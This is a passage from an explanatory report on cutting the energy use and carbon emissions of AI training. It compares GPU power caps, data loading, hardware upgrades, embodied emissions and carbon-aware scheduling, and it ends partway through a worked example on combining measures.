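Zeus, a system from the University of Michigan, finds the power limit automatically. In *Zeus*, You, Chung and Chowdhury (2022) define energy to accuracy as the time needed to train a network to a target accuracy multiplied by the average power drawn. During the first epoch, Zeus tries each power limit briefly, records speed and power, and keeps the best limit for the rest of the run. The steps used for these trials also train the network, so their work isn't wasted.

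Zeus also chooses the batch size, which does affect how many epochs a network needs. It learns the best value over repeated runs of the same job, such as retraining a model on new data each day. On V100 GPUs and six kinds of task, the best power limit alone saved 3.0–31.5%, and the best batch size alone saved 3.4–65.0%. Zeus as a whole saved 15.3–75.8% compared with the largest batch and the highest limit. The savings of up to 75% reported by HPCwire, a trade publication, therefore came mostly from tuning the batch size from a poor starting point, and are a poor guide to what a power cap can save on a well-tuned run.

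A cap slows every part of a job equally, but some GPUs in a large run spend time waiting for others. A later Michigan system, Perseus, slows only the work that no other GPU is waiting for. In a test with 16 A100s, it cut GPU energy per training step from 26.7 to 24.9 kJ, or 7%, without lengthening the step. Its successor, Kareus, also changes when the GPUs exchange data, so that less of each chip sits idle meanwhile. Its developers report up to 28.3% less energy than Perseus for the same training time.

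### Loading the data

All of these settings depend on the GPU always having data to work on. A faster GPU is harder to keep supplied, and in López-Rauhut and colleagues' tests the CPU drew more power as it prepared photographs faster. When loading falls behind, the GPU sits idle while the whole server stays on.

They saw this when they moved ImageNet-1K from a solid-state drive to a mechanical hard disk. The server processed 65% fewer images per joule, so each image took nearly three times as much electricity. Training normally reads photographs in random order, and a hard disk must move its reading head for each one. In their tests with small reads, the disk delivered 239 MB per second when reading in sequence and 0.7 MB per second in random order.

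WebDataset, a storage format, avoids most of that movement by packing the photographs into long files that the program reads from start to finish. The program then shuffles the images in memory. Using this format almost closed the gap with the solid-state drive. It mixes the images less thoroughly than choosing freely from the whole dataset would, and the team did not test whether that affects accuracy.

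Sequential reading matters most for datasets too large to keep in memory. ImageNet-1K takes up about 130 GB and this server had 64 GB of memory, so deleting a quarter of the images would not have made the dataset fit. Sequential reading removes the delay and keeps every image. It also lets a team store a large collection on hard disks. Making a solid-state drive emits more than ten times as much carbon as making a hard disk, although hard disks do more harm through metal depletion and toxic pollution.

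## When does newer hardware lower the total footprint?

Replacing a machine, unlike changing its settings, causes emissions before it saves any, because a factory has to make the new one. A newer chip does the same training run with less electricity, but whether the total footprint falls depends on how much more efficient the chip is, how heavily it is used, how clean the grid is and how much carbon the factory emitted.

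### Efficiency gains across chip generations

López-Rauhut and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Turing cards, from 2018 and 2019, processed about five times as many images per joule as the previous generation. Cards from the next two generations processed about twice as many again. Part of the gain came from software settings that only newer chips support. The researchers also cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that leading machine learning chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year.

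Rodríguez Álvarez, Constantinescu and colleagues (2025), in *CEO-DC*, found that energy efficiency improved at a similar rate, 43% a year, in results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. After four years at that rate, a unit of work takes about a quarter of the electricity. They picked the best entries for each chip and used rated power where no energy measurement existed, so the trend describes well-tuned machines. The gains also vary by task and were much smaller for ResNet than for large language models.

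Google has published figures for its own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025). Schneider, Xu and colleagues logged how much power the chips drew and how many operations they performed across the company's data centers. The embodied figures in the table include each chip's share of its host computer and building. The operational figures use the average carbon intensity of the grids supplying the data centers (366 g/kWh), with no credit for the clean power Google buys.

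| TPU | First used | kWh per quintillion operations | Embodied emissions per chip (kg CO2e) | Operational emissions per chip over six years (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | 2020 | 2.53 | 386 | 3,137 |
| v5e | 2023 | 2.16 | 402 | 3,104 |
| v6e | 2024 | 0.86 | 692 | 5,759 |
| v4 (more powerful line) | 2020 | 1.93 | 693 | 6,187 |
| v5p (more powerful line) | 2023 | 1.65 | 1,101 | 11,532 |

Across the fleet, electricity per operation fell by 60% between the v5e and the v6e, but the saving on fixed jobs was smaller. Schneider and colleagues ran two fine-tuning jobs on both chips. Multiplying their power readings by the time per step gives a saving of 36% on one job and 26% on the other. They suggest that the newer chip may waste less power when idle, which would help the fleet more than a busy test machine. Their count also treats operations in short and long number formats as equal,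 so wider use of short formats would lower the fleet figure too.

NVIDIA says its B200 can be up to 15 times as energy-efficient as the H100 at inference. At the chips' rated power, however, the B200 does only about 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt. The rest of the gain must come from other sources, such as 4-bit arithmetic, larger memory and faster links between chips, and a training job may not benefit from all of these. NVIDIA's *Every Watt Counts* (2026) gives preview results in which the company's Vera Rubin system handles up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as its predecessor, on one language model at one response speed. The same post reports that emissions per unit of computing capacity fell 75% over three years, but part of that fall came from customers buying renewable power.

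### Emissions from making a chip

Independent estimates of manufacturing emissions are recent. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, studied 174 NVIDIA workstation cards released since 2013. For a card with a processor of area $A$ square centimetres and $m$ gigabytes of memory, their figures amount to

$$
M \approx 1.97A + 1.84m + 33.4 \ \text{kg CO}_2\text{e}
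$$

The constant covers the casing, heat sink and circuit board. Emissions per card rose from about 50 kg to about 200 kg over the period, and memory is now the largest source. Morand and colleagues estimate that making the AI cards NVIDIA sold in the year to September 2024 emitted about 698,000 tonnes (range 430,000 to 1,074,000).

Morand and colleagues put the H100 at 225 kg. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*, which an outside reviewer checked, gives 1,312 kg for a board with eight GPUs, or 164 kg each. Part of the gap arises because Morand and colleagues include 176 kg for 96 GB of memory, whereas each GPU on NVIDIA's board has 80 GB. With 80 GB, their formula gives about 197 kg. The formula also assumes memory chips of 2015–2021 density, which probably overstates the footprint of newer, denser ones.

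Making the B200 board emits more carbon, 2,274 kg by NVIDIA's figures, or about 284 kg per GPU. But because the B200 is faster, NVIDIA reports a 24% fall in embodied emissions per unit of computing, from 0.66 to 0.50 grams per quintillion operations. Schneider and colleagues report 38 to 114 grams for TPUs. NVIDIA's figures match a board running nonstop for four years at its highest advertised 16-bit speed, while Schneider and colleagues counted the operations their chips actually performed and included the host computer and the building. The 24% may be a fair comparison of the two boards, but 0.50 grams is far too low for estimating the footprint of a real training run.

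### The break-even point

An upgrade lowers emissions once the electricity it saves, multiplied by the carbon intensity, exceeds the embodied emissions of the new device. Suppose the old chip uses $E$ kilowatt-hours a year on a fixed amount of work, and the new one is $g$ times as efficient. With carbon intensity $I$ and embodied emissions $M$, the break-even time in years is

$$
t^* = \frac{M}{E\,(1 - 1/g)\, I}
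$$

The formula leaves out the emissions from making the old chip because replacing the chip can't undo them. Each doubling of efficiency also saves less electricity than the one before. The first saves half of the original amount, and the second saves a quarter.

Take NVIDIA's 164 kg for an H100 and the two grids used earlier, the global average of 445 g/kWh and Lesotho's 21 g/kWh. The new GPU must save about 370 kWh on the first grid and 7,800 kWh on the second. If the old GPU drew 300 W and the new one does the same work with half the electricity, the saving is 150 W whenever the old one would have been running:

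$$
\frac{370}{0.15} \approx 2{,}500 \text{ hours}, \qquad \frac{7{,}800}{0.15} = 52{,}000 \text{ hours}
$$

That is about three and a half months on the average grid and six years on Lesotho's if the work kept the old GPU busy around the clock, or about 11 months and 20 years if it kept the GPU busy 30% of the time.

The answer also depends on what else the owner has to replace. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues use 1,780 kg for a server without its GPUs, shared among four. Adding that share brings the H100's figure to 609 kg and multiplies each of these times by 3.7. *SCARIF* (2024) describes an upgrade from a server with one V100 GPU to a server with one A100. If the new server's embodied emissions are 2,542 kg, the upgrade might not break even within a four-year lifetime. ACT, a model that estimates emissions from chip manufacturing, gives about 70 kg, and with that figure the upgrade breaks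 even in less than a year.

The efficiency gain $g$ can vary with load. In *CarbonSim*, Hans, Zhao and Lee (2026) compared computers without AI accelerators and found that a 2020 machine used less energy than a 2022 one under light load, but more under heavy load. Newer machines can draw more power at light load.

### Six years of upgrades on one server

López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated how different choices would have affected a laboratory server's emissions from 2021 to 2026. The server and its GPU, an RTX 2080 Ti, date from 2019. In each scenario, the server trains on a fixed number of images per day, enough to keep the old GPU busy either 30% or 90% of the time at the start. The table gives total emissions, embodied plus operational, for a server running in Germany.

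| Choice | Light use (30%) | Heavy use (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old GPU, update the software, switch off when idle | 1,956 kg | 3,872 kg |
| Same, but never update PyTorch | +23% | +35% |
| Same, but leave the server on when idle | +64% | +16% |
| Buy a new GPU in 2021 | 0% | −13% |
| Buy new GPUs in 2021 and 2024 | +10% | −10% |
| Buy a new server with each new GPU | +130% | +51% |

The 2021 card, an RTX A6000, added 253 kg of embodied emissions. Over the six years, it saved about 750 kg of operational emissions under heavy use, but only about 250 kg under light use, which just offset the emissions from making it. The 2024 card, an RTX 5000 Ada, added 227 kg and saved only about 120 kg more by the end of 2026, even under heavy use.

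That last result depends partly on the accounting. López-Rauhut and colleagues assign the whole footprint of the 2024 card to its first three years because their scenarios end there. At the same rate of saving, the card would break even after nearly six years, so a laboratory that kept it until 2030 would slightly reduce its total footprint.

The estimate of embodied emissions is uncertain too. Morand and colleagues' formula gives about 134 kg for the A6000, roughly half the figure López-Rauhut and colleagues used. With the lower figure, the 2021 upgrade would have cut emissions under light use by about 6% instead of leaving them unchanged.

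New servers were the worst choice because they added 2,360 kg of embodied emissions and barely improved efficiency. In tests, computers with processors from 2014 to 2020 trained the network about equally well once they had the same GPU. The server draws 80 W when idle and 0.2 W when off, and under light use the idle hours added about as much carbon as making five A6000 cards.

A growing workload strengthens the case for one upgrade. When the number of images doubled every three years, a new GPU in 2021 cut emissions by 9% if the starting workload was light. If it was heavy, the old GPU could not handle the work, so an upgrade was unavoidable, and a second upgrade saved only 2% more. If the laboratory instead uses the faster card to do extra training, emissions rise.

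The country where the card runs affects the result more than the choice of card does. The table shows the 2021 upgrade under heavy use, with the break-even time calculated from the average yearly saving.

| Country | Change in total emissions | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | −18% | about 1 year |
| Germany | −13% | about 2 years |
| South-central Sweden | +18% | about 34 years |

An efficient chip saves little carbon where electricity is already clean. In *TCO2*, Baeuerle, Bodner and colleagues (2025) found that database servers take from months to tens of years to offset their embodied carbon, depending on the grid.

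### Water and minerals

An upgrade that lowers carbon emissions can still worsen other impacts. López-Rauhut and colleagues measured water use in litres weighted by local water scarcity. Under heavy use in Germany, generating the server's electricity over six years took 191 weighted litres, while making the hardware took about 330,000. The 2021 upgrade saved 50 weighted litres near the power stations but added roughly 70,000 where materials are mined and chips are made.

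They describe embodied water use as at least three orders of magnitude greater than operational water use. That holds for their German and Polish figures, but in Sweden, where operational water use was higher, the ratio was about 220 when the hardware was heavily used. The embodied figures are rough estimates, and the operational ones leave out cooling, so the ratio would be smaller for a data center that evaporates water to cool its machines. It would have to be hundreds of times smaller to reverse the result.

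Operating the hardware adds little to mineral depletion. Life-cycle studies express this depletion as an equivalent weight of antimony, a scarce metal, so that a gram of a rare metal counts for more than a gram of a common one. Keeping the old GPU used up the equivalent of 84 g of antimony. One new card raised this to 92 g, two to 100 g, and two new servers with their GPUs to 308 g. Efficiency gains cannot recover the metal, so every upgrade increases depletion.

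Morand and colleagues estimate about 6 g per card, close to the 8 g in these scenarios. Nearly all of their estimate comes from the parts around the chips, such as the circuit board and the heat sink. Their formula assigns the same amount of metal to these parts on every card, so it cannot show whether designs have become more or less wasteful.

For frontier models too, whether electricity use or manufacturing does more harm depends on the kind of environmental impact. *More than Carbon* (2025) assesses the training of GPT-4 on A100 GPUs across 16 kinds of impact. Electricity use during training caused 96% of the climate impact and was the larger source in ten categories, and manufacturing was the larger source in the other six.

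### Data centers

Data centers usually work their chips harder than laboratories do, which shortens the break-even time. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues modelled AI data centers in several countries, assuming every machine is fully busy. In Poland, replacing four-year-old chips with B200s would cut emissions by 75% for the same work. The cut rises to 80% for five-year-old chips and 88% for six-year-old ones on high-carbon grids.

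These savings depend on the average efficiency trend, and individual tasks can fall well short of it. For BERT, the same team calculated how much more work a new chip could do in Virginia before its total emissions matched those of running the old one. Turned into savings for a fixed workload, their figures give:

- 87% for replacing a V100 (2018) with a B200 (2024)
- 47% for replacing an A100 (2020) with a B200
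- 9% for replacing an H100 (2023) with a B200

The B200 came out four years after the A100, and the saving was 47%, not 75%. Replacing a chip after one generation barely helped.

On clean grids, efficiency must also improve faster for replacement to lower emissions. In France, replacing four-year-old chips lowers emissions only if efficiency doubles at least every 63 months, and in Switzerland, at least every 75 months. On average, efficiency doubles much faster, about every two years. But efficiency on ResNet has improved so slowly that, under the model, a five-year replacement cycle is best for it in both countries.

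Using measured power, Schneider and colleagues report that emissions per training step fell by 39% and 27% on the two fine-tuning jobs when they moved from the v5e to the v6e. Both figures include the embodied emissions of the old chip. For an operator that already owns v5e chips, those emissions have already occurred, so the savings from replacing the chips drop to about 18% and 8%. These figures account for the clean power Google buys. At the average carbon intensity of the grids, the savings would be about 30% and 19%.

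Both studies probably overstate the benefit of replacing machines that are idle for much of the day. *Sustainable Processing-in-DRAM Integration and Replacement for Transformer Inference Servers* (2026) notes that servers answering requests rarely run at peak utilisation. Schneider and colleagues put a machine's idle power at about 60% of its average power, so a new chip that sits idle saves little.

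Cleaner electricity will also increase embodied emissions' share of a chip's lifetime total. For a TPU, that share is about 10% at average grid intensity, and about 25–30% after counting Google's purchases of clean power. If clean sources covered 90% of the company's demand hour by hour, the share for the v6e would be about 60%. Extending a chip's life would then save more carbon than it does now.

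Recent studies reach different conclusions about how often data centers should replace hardware. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) claims that replacing servers every two to three years prevents data centers from becoming carbon neutral, no matter how efficient their buildings are. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues conclude that replacing hardware more often would lower total emissions in every region they modelled. Both can be right, because frequent replacement can cut total emissions substantially and still leave a large manufacturing footprint that clean electricity at the data center cannot remove.

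Costs encourage operators to wait longer. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues estimate that a new chip pays for itself financially on a cycle of about six years. A four-year cycle would need a carbon price of $512 per tonne, compared with a global average of $32. But companies racing to build larger models are under pressure to buy new hardware as soon as it is available, according to the trade publication Electronics360.

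A company that buys chips for that reason may also keep its old ones running. The calculations above then no longer apply, because they assume that the new chip replaces the old one. Selling the old chips has a less certain effect. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running a language model with 70 billion weights on second-hand V100s, which causes no new manufacturing emissions. If the buyer would otherwise have bought new GPUs, reuse avoids the emissions from making them, but on a high-carbon grid the extra electricity that old chips need could cancel that saving.

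## How much can scheduling save?

The same training run can emit very different amounts of carbon depending on where and when it happens. A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, can send a job to a cleaner grid or hold it until the local grid is cleaner. Both lower the carbon intensity $I$ in the accounting formula without changing the model or the dataset. A scheduler can also pack jobs onto fewer machines, which saves electricity because idle machines still draw power.

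### Running jobs where electricity is cleaner

Choosing where to train can save more carbon than any measure covered so far. The 118 kWh ResNet-50 run described earlier emits about 155 kg of CO2e in Turkmenistan, 53 kg on an average grid and 2.5 kg in Lesotho. Moving it from an average grid to Lesotho cuts its operational emissions by 95%. Its share of manufacturing emissions, roughly 4 to 13 kg by the earlier estimate, stays the same, so the total falls by 77–89%.

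Few teams could rent a GPU in Lesotho, but some commercial data centers have similarly clean power. Lakim and colleagues cite 27 g/kWh for Google's site in Montreal, where the run would emit about 3 kg. Running the same chips in a data center with a PUE of 1.1 instead of 1.58 also cuts electricity use by 30%.

The project to build Noor, an Arabic language model, emitted 36.5 tonnes, including 23.7 tonnes from training in the United Arab Emirates at 600 g/kWh. Lakim and colleagues calculate that running all the computing in France would have cut the total to 14.9 tonnes. Their breakdown suggests that the estimate is for moving only the Emirati training runs and leaving the data in Bahrain. Storing and moving that data took just 3.5 MWh but emitted 4.2 tonnes, because the grid there emits 1,188 g/kWh. Flights between Paris and Abu Dhabi added another 6.3 tonnes, which scheduling cannot reduce.

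### What stops jobs from moving

*On the Limitations of Carbon-Aware Temporal and Spatial Workload Shifting* (Sukprasert, Souza and colleagues, 2024) examines carbon intensity in 123 regions worldwide from 2020 to 2022 and finds that moving jobs to clean regions requires a lot of idle capacity there.

Crowding would make the problem worse. Hanafy, Sukprasert and colleagues found in *Untangling the Carbon-Cost Tradeoffs and Stampede Effect Challenges in Cloud Computing* that peak demand at a data center could rise about tenfold if many customers moved their work to the same clean region or hour. Building machines to handle those peaks would add embodied emissions, and the machines would sit idle the rest of the time.

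Distance to the data center matters little for training, since nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Answering users' requests from farther away adds delay, but the delay can be small. In Hanafy and colleagues' tests, sending requests to cleaner data centers within Europe cut emissions by 63% and added 17 milliseconds of network delay.

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Low-Carbon Electricity for Practical and Sustainable DNN Training*, note that the European Union's data protection regulation may also prevent a team from moving a job. They give large datasets as another obstacle, which would be an argument against keeping datasets large, but their examples include ImageNet, which is easy to move. The table uses Lakim and colleagues' estimate of 6.38 kWh per terabyte transferred and assumes a connection of one gigabit per second.

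| Data | Size | Energy to move it | Time to move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0.13 TB | 0.8 kWh | 17 minutes |
| Noor's processed web text | 25 TB | 160 kWh | 2.3 days |
| Noor's raw web pages | 210 TB | 1,340 kWh | 19 days |

Moving ImageNet takes under 1% of the electricity of one 300-epoch training run, and moving Noor's processed text takes under 1% of the electricity used to train its largest model. The true figures may be even lower, since Wilson and colleagues point out that estimates per terabyte can be far too high because a network draws nearly the same power whether or not it is busy.

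Time, transfer fees and the need to store a second copy are therefore bigger obstacles to moving large datasets than energy is. A team with hundreds of terabytes of video or raw web pages may well decide not to move, though keeping less data would make moving easier. But for a dataset the size of ImageNet, pruning a quarter of the images would shorten the transfer by only about four minutes.

### Running jobs when electricity is cleaner

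A job can also wait for cleaner power. In Denmark, Anthony and colleagues estimated, a model trained in the cleanest hours of the day may emit a quarter as much as one trained at peak hours. But few training jobs fit into the cleanest hours. If $\bar I_{\text{chosen}}$ is the average carbon intensity in the hours when the job runs, and $\bar I_{\text{all}}$ is the average over all hours, then

$$
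\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{\bar I_{\text{chosen}}}{\bar I_{\text{all}}}
$$

Scheduling saves nothing for a job that needs every hour, because the average carbon intensity over its running hours equals the overall average. Suppose instead that a machine is busy 80% of the time and can be idle during the dirtiest fifth of hours, when carbon intensity is 1.5 times the overall average. The remaining hours average $(1 - 0.2 \times 1.5)/0.8 = 0.875$ of the overall figure, so scheduling cuts emissions by 12.5%.

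*Let's Wait Awhile* (Wiesner, Behnke and colleagues, 2021) reports that the carbon intensity of Germany's electricity in 2020 averaged 329 g/kWh on weekdays and 244 g/kWh at weekends, when demand is lower and fossil-fuel plants produce less. The average for the whole week is about 304 g/kWh, so running only at weekends would cut emissions by 20% compared with running evenly through the week.

For the ResNet-50 run, that means about 29 kg instead of 36 kg. But the run takes 204 hours, so it would need five weekends. If the machine sat idle on the weekdays in between, it would use about 72 kWh, based on Lakim and colleagues' figure of 150 W of idle power per GPU. That would emit 24 kg, over three times the saving.

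Switching the machine off avoids this waste, but the machine does less work over its lifetime, so the run's share of embodied emissions rises from about 4 kg to 13 kg. That increase of about 9 kg is still more than the 7 kg saved. The team could fill the weekdays with other jobs, but those jobs would use the dirtier electricity, and the machine's total emissions would not fall. Waiting therefore helps only if the machine would have been idle for some hours anyway.

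### Experiments with delayed jobs

Wiesner and colleagues simulated 3,387 training jobs in Germany, Great Britain, France and California. The jobs, modelled on an NVIDIA research project, lasted from four hours to four days and started at random during working hours. The table shows how much carbon the scheduler saved, depending on the deadline and whether it could pause jobs.

| Results needed by | Job runs in one piece | Job can pause |
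|---|---|---|
| 9 am on the next working day | 2.5–6.3% | 5.7–8.5% |
| 9 am on the next Monday or Thursday | 6.1–14.4% | 13.3–18.9% |

Training jobs suit this kind of scheduling because they regularly save their state and can resume from it. But Wiesner and colleagues left out jobs that run for weeks or months, since forecasts of carbon intensity reach only a few days ahead, so their results don't cover the largest language models. The same percentage saving also avoids fewer emissions on a clean grid. Even 18.9% of France's average of 56 g/kWh is only about 11 g/kWh.

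Savings in a real system are smaller. *Shaved Ice* (2025) reports that Google's carbon-aware scheduling cut power use by 1–2% across its data centers during the most carbon-intensive periods.

*OpenDC-STEAM* (Niewenhuis, Talluri and colleagues, 2026) explains why the early estimates were too high. For example, five jobs might arrive while the grid is dirty at a data center with three machines. The scheduler delays all five to the same clean period, but only three can start then, and one of their machines fails. The interrupted job and the two still waiting run later, when the grid is dirty again. A calculation that treats each job separately would count five successful moves, although only two jobs finished on clean power.

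Niewenhuis and colleagues simulated whole data centers, including the power that idle machines draw, using records of real jobs and carbon data from 158 regions. Their scheduler held each job until carbon intensity was in the lowest 35% of the coming week's forecast, but for no more than 24 hours. On average this cut operational emissions by 2.06% for a Dutch research cluster, 0.74% for an Italian supercomputer and 2.85% for a Google data center. The Italian supercomputer is the closest match to AI training, because over 90% of its jobs used GPUs. Jobs on the Dutch cluster waited 14 hours on average.

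Niewenhuis and colleagues used a simple rule, and they acknowledge that a better one could save more. Hanafy and colleagues report a 29.2% saving for jobs in California with a deadline 24 hours later, but their scheduler knew future carbon intensity. California's carbon intensity also swings widely each day because the state relies heavily on solar power. Hanafy and colleagues found that giving up about 4% of the carbon savings could halve the delays.

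A scheduler can also slow a job down instead of stopping it. Yang and colleagues' system, Chase, forecasts carbon intensity for the next period from the previous day's data, then lowers the GPU's power cap when electricity is dirtier. In a test training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one A40 GPU, using carbon data from the central United States, Chase cut emissions by 13.6% and training took 2.5% longer.

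However, they compared Chase only with a run at the full 300 W, so the result combines the effect of timing with the saving from a power cap. The run was only 2.5% longer, so little of the work can have moved to cleaner hours. Most of the 13.6% probably came from using less electricity, which a fixed cap could also have achieved.

### Packing jobs onto fewer machines

Packing work onto fewer servers saves electricity on any grid. The eight-GPU server described earlier draws 1.8 kW when idle and 7.8 kW in its most demanding training run. Ten of these servers, each busy half the time, draw 48 kW on average. If the scheduler puts the same work on five servers and switches off the rest, the total falls to 39 kW, or 19% less. If the ten servers are each busy 80% of the time, packing saves about 5%.

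Niewenhuis and colleagues tested how many machines each of their three data centers needed to keep fewer than 1% of jobs late, counting a job as late if it finished more than 24 hours after its expected time. The Dutch cluster needed 200 of its 277 machines, the Italian one 750 of 972 and Google's 900 of 1,534. Removing the surplus machines would have cut total emissions, including embodied ones, by 14%, 12% and 35% respectively.

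The 35% is the least certain of these figures. Google hides details of its hardware in the published records, so Niewenhuis and colleagues had to estimate its power use and could not check the result. Simulated power for the other two data centers was within about 6% of measurements.

Spare machines also protect against failures. When the simulation included breakdowns, the Italian data center needed 850 machines and its saving fell from 12% to 5%. Google's data center could not meet the 1% target even with all its machines, although the simulation may have assumed more failures than Google has.

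Packing can conflict with waiting for cleaner power, because delayed jobs need free machines when cleaner power becomes available. For the Italian data center, removing surplus machines alone cut emissions by 15% on average across the 158 regions. Adding time shifting reduced the saving to 12.5%.

Batteries avoid this conflict because they store clean electricity while jobs run as usual. In the same simulations, they cut total emissions by 3–5% on average. But they raised emissions in about a third of the regions, where carbon intensity varied too little for the savings to offset the emissions from making the batteries.

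### Data centers that cut power on request

Grid operators have their own reason to want flexible data centers. They must build enough power plants and lines to meet the year's highest demand, so a data center that can use less power at that moment is easier to connect. The company Emerald AI has developed control software for this purpose and tested it on working clusters.

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a May 2025 test in Phoenix, Arizona, that cut the power use of 256 A100 GPUs by 25% for three hours during two local demand peaks. The researchers sorted jobs by how much slowdown their users would accept, from none to 50%. Software then capped the power of flexible jobs, paused them, or gave them fewer GPUs, and every job stayed within its slowdown limit.

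Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, went further with 96 newer GPUs in London. Over five days, the cluster met all of its more than 200 power targets. In one test, modelled on a British power failure in 2019, it had no advance notice and cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In another, it reduced power for up to ten hours while the most important jobs ran at nearly full speed.

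They also tested shifting work between places. When they capped a cluster in Virginia for three hours, the system sent some requests to an identical cluster in Chicago, whose power use rose by 3.1 kW. Users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer. The requests came from a benchmarking tool, not real customers.

These trials are good evidence that AI clusters can lower peak demand, but they do not show that emissions fall. A job under a power cap often uses less energy overall, but pausing a job mostly delays its electricity use. Even if the postponed work were never run, a 25% cut for three hours would save only about 3% of that day's electricity. The London cluster also followed a carbon intensity signal that changed every five minutes, using less power when the grid was dirtier, but Williams and colleagues do not report how much carbon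 was saved.

Flexible scheduling appeals to the industry mainly because it allows growth. Colangelo and colleagues cite research suggesting that if data centers cut power by 25% for up to 200 hours a year, the United States could connect up to 100 GW of new ones. The cuts would save at most about 0.6% of each data center's yearly electricity, so the new data centers would add far more demand than the cuts remove.

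### Average and marginal carbon intensity

The carbon intensities used so far are averages, calculated by dividing the emissions of all the power plants running at a given time by the electricity they produce. But when a data center uses one more kilowatt-hour, usually only one kind of plant increases its output. The emissions per kilowatt-hour from that kind of plant are the marginal carbon intensity.

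The difference can erase a saving. The table describes an invented grid, using Wiesner and colleagues' emissions figures for each source (16 g/kWh for nuclear, 12 for wind, 46 for solar, 469 for gas and 1,001 for coal). The last two columns show the effect of moving one kilowatt-hour of a job's electricity use out of the evening.

| Time | Power supply | Average (g/kWh) | Extra power comes from | Change by average | Change by marginal |
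|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 4 GW nuclear, 1 GW coal, 5 GW gas | 341 | gas | – | – |
| Sunny midday | 4 GW nuclear, 1 GW coal, 3 GW solar, 2 GW gas | 214 | gas | −127 g | 0 |
| Windy night | 4 GW nuclear, 1.5 GW wind, 0.5 GW coal | 97 | coal | −244 g | +532 g |
| Midday with surplus solar | 4 GW nuclear, 6 GW solar | 34 | solar that would go to waste | −307 g | about −469 g |

Moving the job to an ordinary sunny midday does not cut its emissions, because a gas plant supplies the extra power at both times. Moving it to a windy night more than doubles its emissions because a half-used coal plant raises its output, even though the grid's average emissions per unit of electricity are much lower then. Moving the job does cut emissions when the grid has more solar power than it can use.

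The same problem applies to moving jobs to weekends in Germany. Electricity is cleaner then mainly because fossil-fuel plants reduce their output, and those plants may well supply the extra power for the moved jobs. Relocation has this problem too. If a country already uses all its hydroelectric power, a new data center there may in effect run on electricity imported from a neighbour's coal plants.

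Wiesner and colleagues agree that marginal intensity better describes the effect of shifting jobs, but they used average intensity. No one can directly observe which plant responds to a particular job, because suppliers decide separately, based on prices and forecasts. Marginal intensity has to be estimated using probabilities, and they judged the estimates too uncertain to guide a scheduler. They note that Google's system also used averages. The savings in their table are therefore correct as accounting, but the actual change in power plant emissions could be larger, smaller or zero.

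If data centers shift their demand routinely, they can also change which power plants companies build and close. Knittel, Senga and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid*, modelled this for three parts of the United States in 2030. They let data centers move up to 20% of their demand by up to 24 hours, and the model chose the cheapest way to run and expand the whole power system. Costs fell in every region, but emissions did not:

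- In Texas, where wind and solar were set to supply 54% of electricity, flexible data centers cut the power system's emissions by up to 40%.
- In the Mid-Atlantic states and the western grid, where the share was 22% and 33%, emissions rose by as much as 3%.

In the Mid-Atlantic, the model first moved work into hours with plenty of renewable power and, once that ran out, into hours when coal was cheap. Coal plants are expensive to turn up and down, so steadier demand suits them, and their average output rose from 50% to 59% of capacity. To test whether renewables explained the difference, Knittel and colleagues raised the modeled cost of wind and solar in Texas by 30%. The renewable share dropped to 21%, and the emissions benefit disappeared.

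These data centers shifted their load to cut costs rather than carbon, so a carbon-aware scheduler might do better in the Mid-Atlantic. Achieving the full cost savings would also take far more shifting than the trials have attempted. According to MIT Sloan, data centers would have to move more than 20% of their consumption away from peak hours, and sometimes as much as 50%. The Phoenix cluster cut its power by 25%, but only for three hours on two days.

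## How do these savings compare with pruning, and do they add up?

Most of these measures act on different terms of the accounting formula, so a team can often use several at once. The savings in the table are in different units because some researchers measured electricity, while others timed training runs or simulated emissions.

| Measure | Term it changes | Saving | Conditions | Where it applies |
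|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning a quarter of ImageNet-1K | Lowers $N$ | 24–33% of energy per epoch | Same number of epochs; selection can cost a full run | Training, storage |
| Mixture-of-experts model | Lowers $e$ | 72% of GPU energy per token, against a dense model with about as many weights in total | Quality not compared; needs well-tuned software | Training, inference |
| Hybrid attention | Lowers $N$ | 35% fewer tokens to the same loss | No energy readings | Training; inference on long texts |
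| Muon instead of AdamW | Lowers $N$, raises $e$ | From 5% more time to about 43% less | Works best with large models and batches | Training |
| Software settings | Lowers $e$ and $t$ | Up to 75% of energy per image | Recent GPU, with no settings on at the start | Training, partly inference |
| Power cap | Lowers $e$, raises $t$ | 3–32% of energy | Best limit differs by chip and job | Training, inference |
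| One new GPU | Lowers $e$, raises $M$ | From 18% less total CO2e (Poland) to 18% more (Sweden) | Busy server, fixed workload, six years | Training, inference, hardware |
| Moving to a cleaner grid | Lowers $I$ | Up to 95% of operational CO2e | Average grid to Lesotho; average carbon intensity | Training, some inference |
| Waiting for cleaner power | Lowers $I$ | 0.7–2.9% of operational CO2e | Simulated data centers, delays up to 24 hours | Training |
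| Removing surplus machines | Lowers idle energy and $M$ | 12–35% of total CO2e | Simulated; smaller once machines break down | Training, inference, hardware |

For a single run on a machine the team already has, pruning a quarter of the images saves about as much as an unusually effective power cap, and much less than the software settings save for a program that uses none of them. Pruning can remove rare examples, whereas the cap leaves the finished network unchanged. Moving the run elsewhere can cut carbon the most, but it saves electricity only if the new building or its machines are more efficient.

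### Combining two measures

Independent savings multiply. The 300-epoch ResNet-50 run uses 118 kWh, and pruning a quarter of the images brings it down to about 79 kWh, a saving of 39. Now suppose that software settings had already cut the energy per image to a quarter. The run would use about 30 kWh, and pruning would save only about 10 more:

$$
118 \text{ kWh} \times 0.25 \times 0.67 \approx 20 \text{ kWh}
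$$

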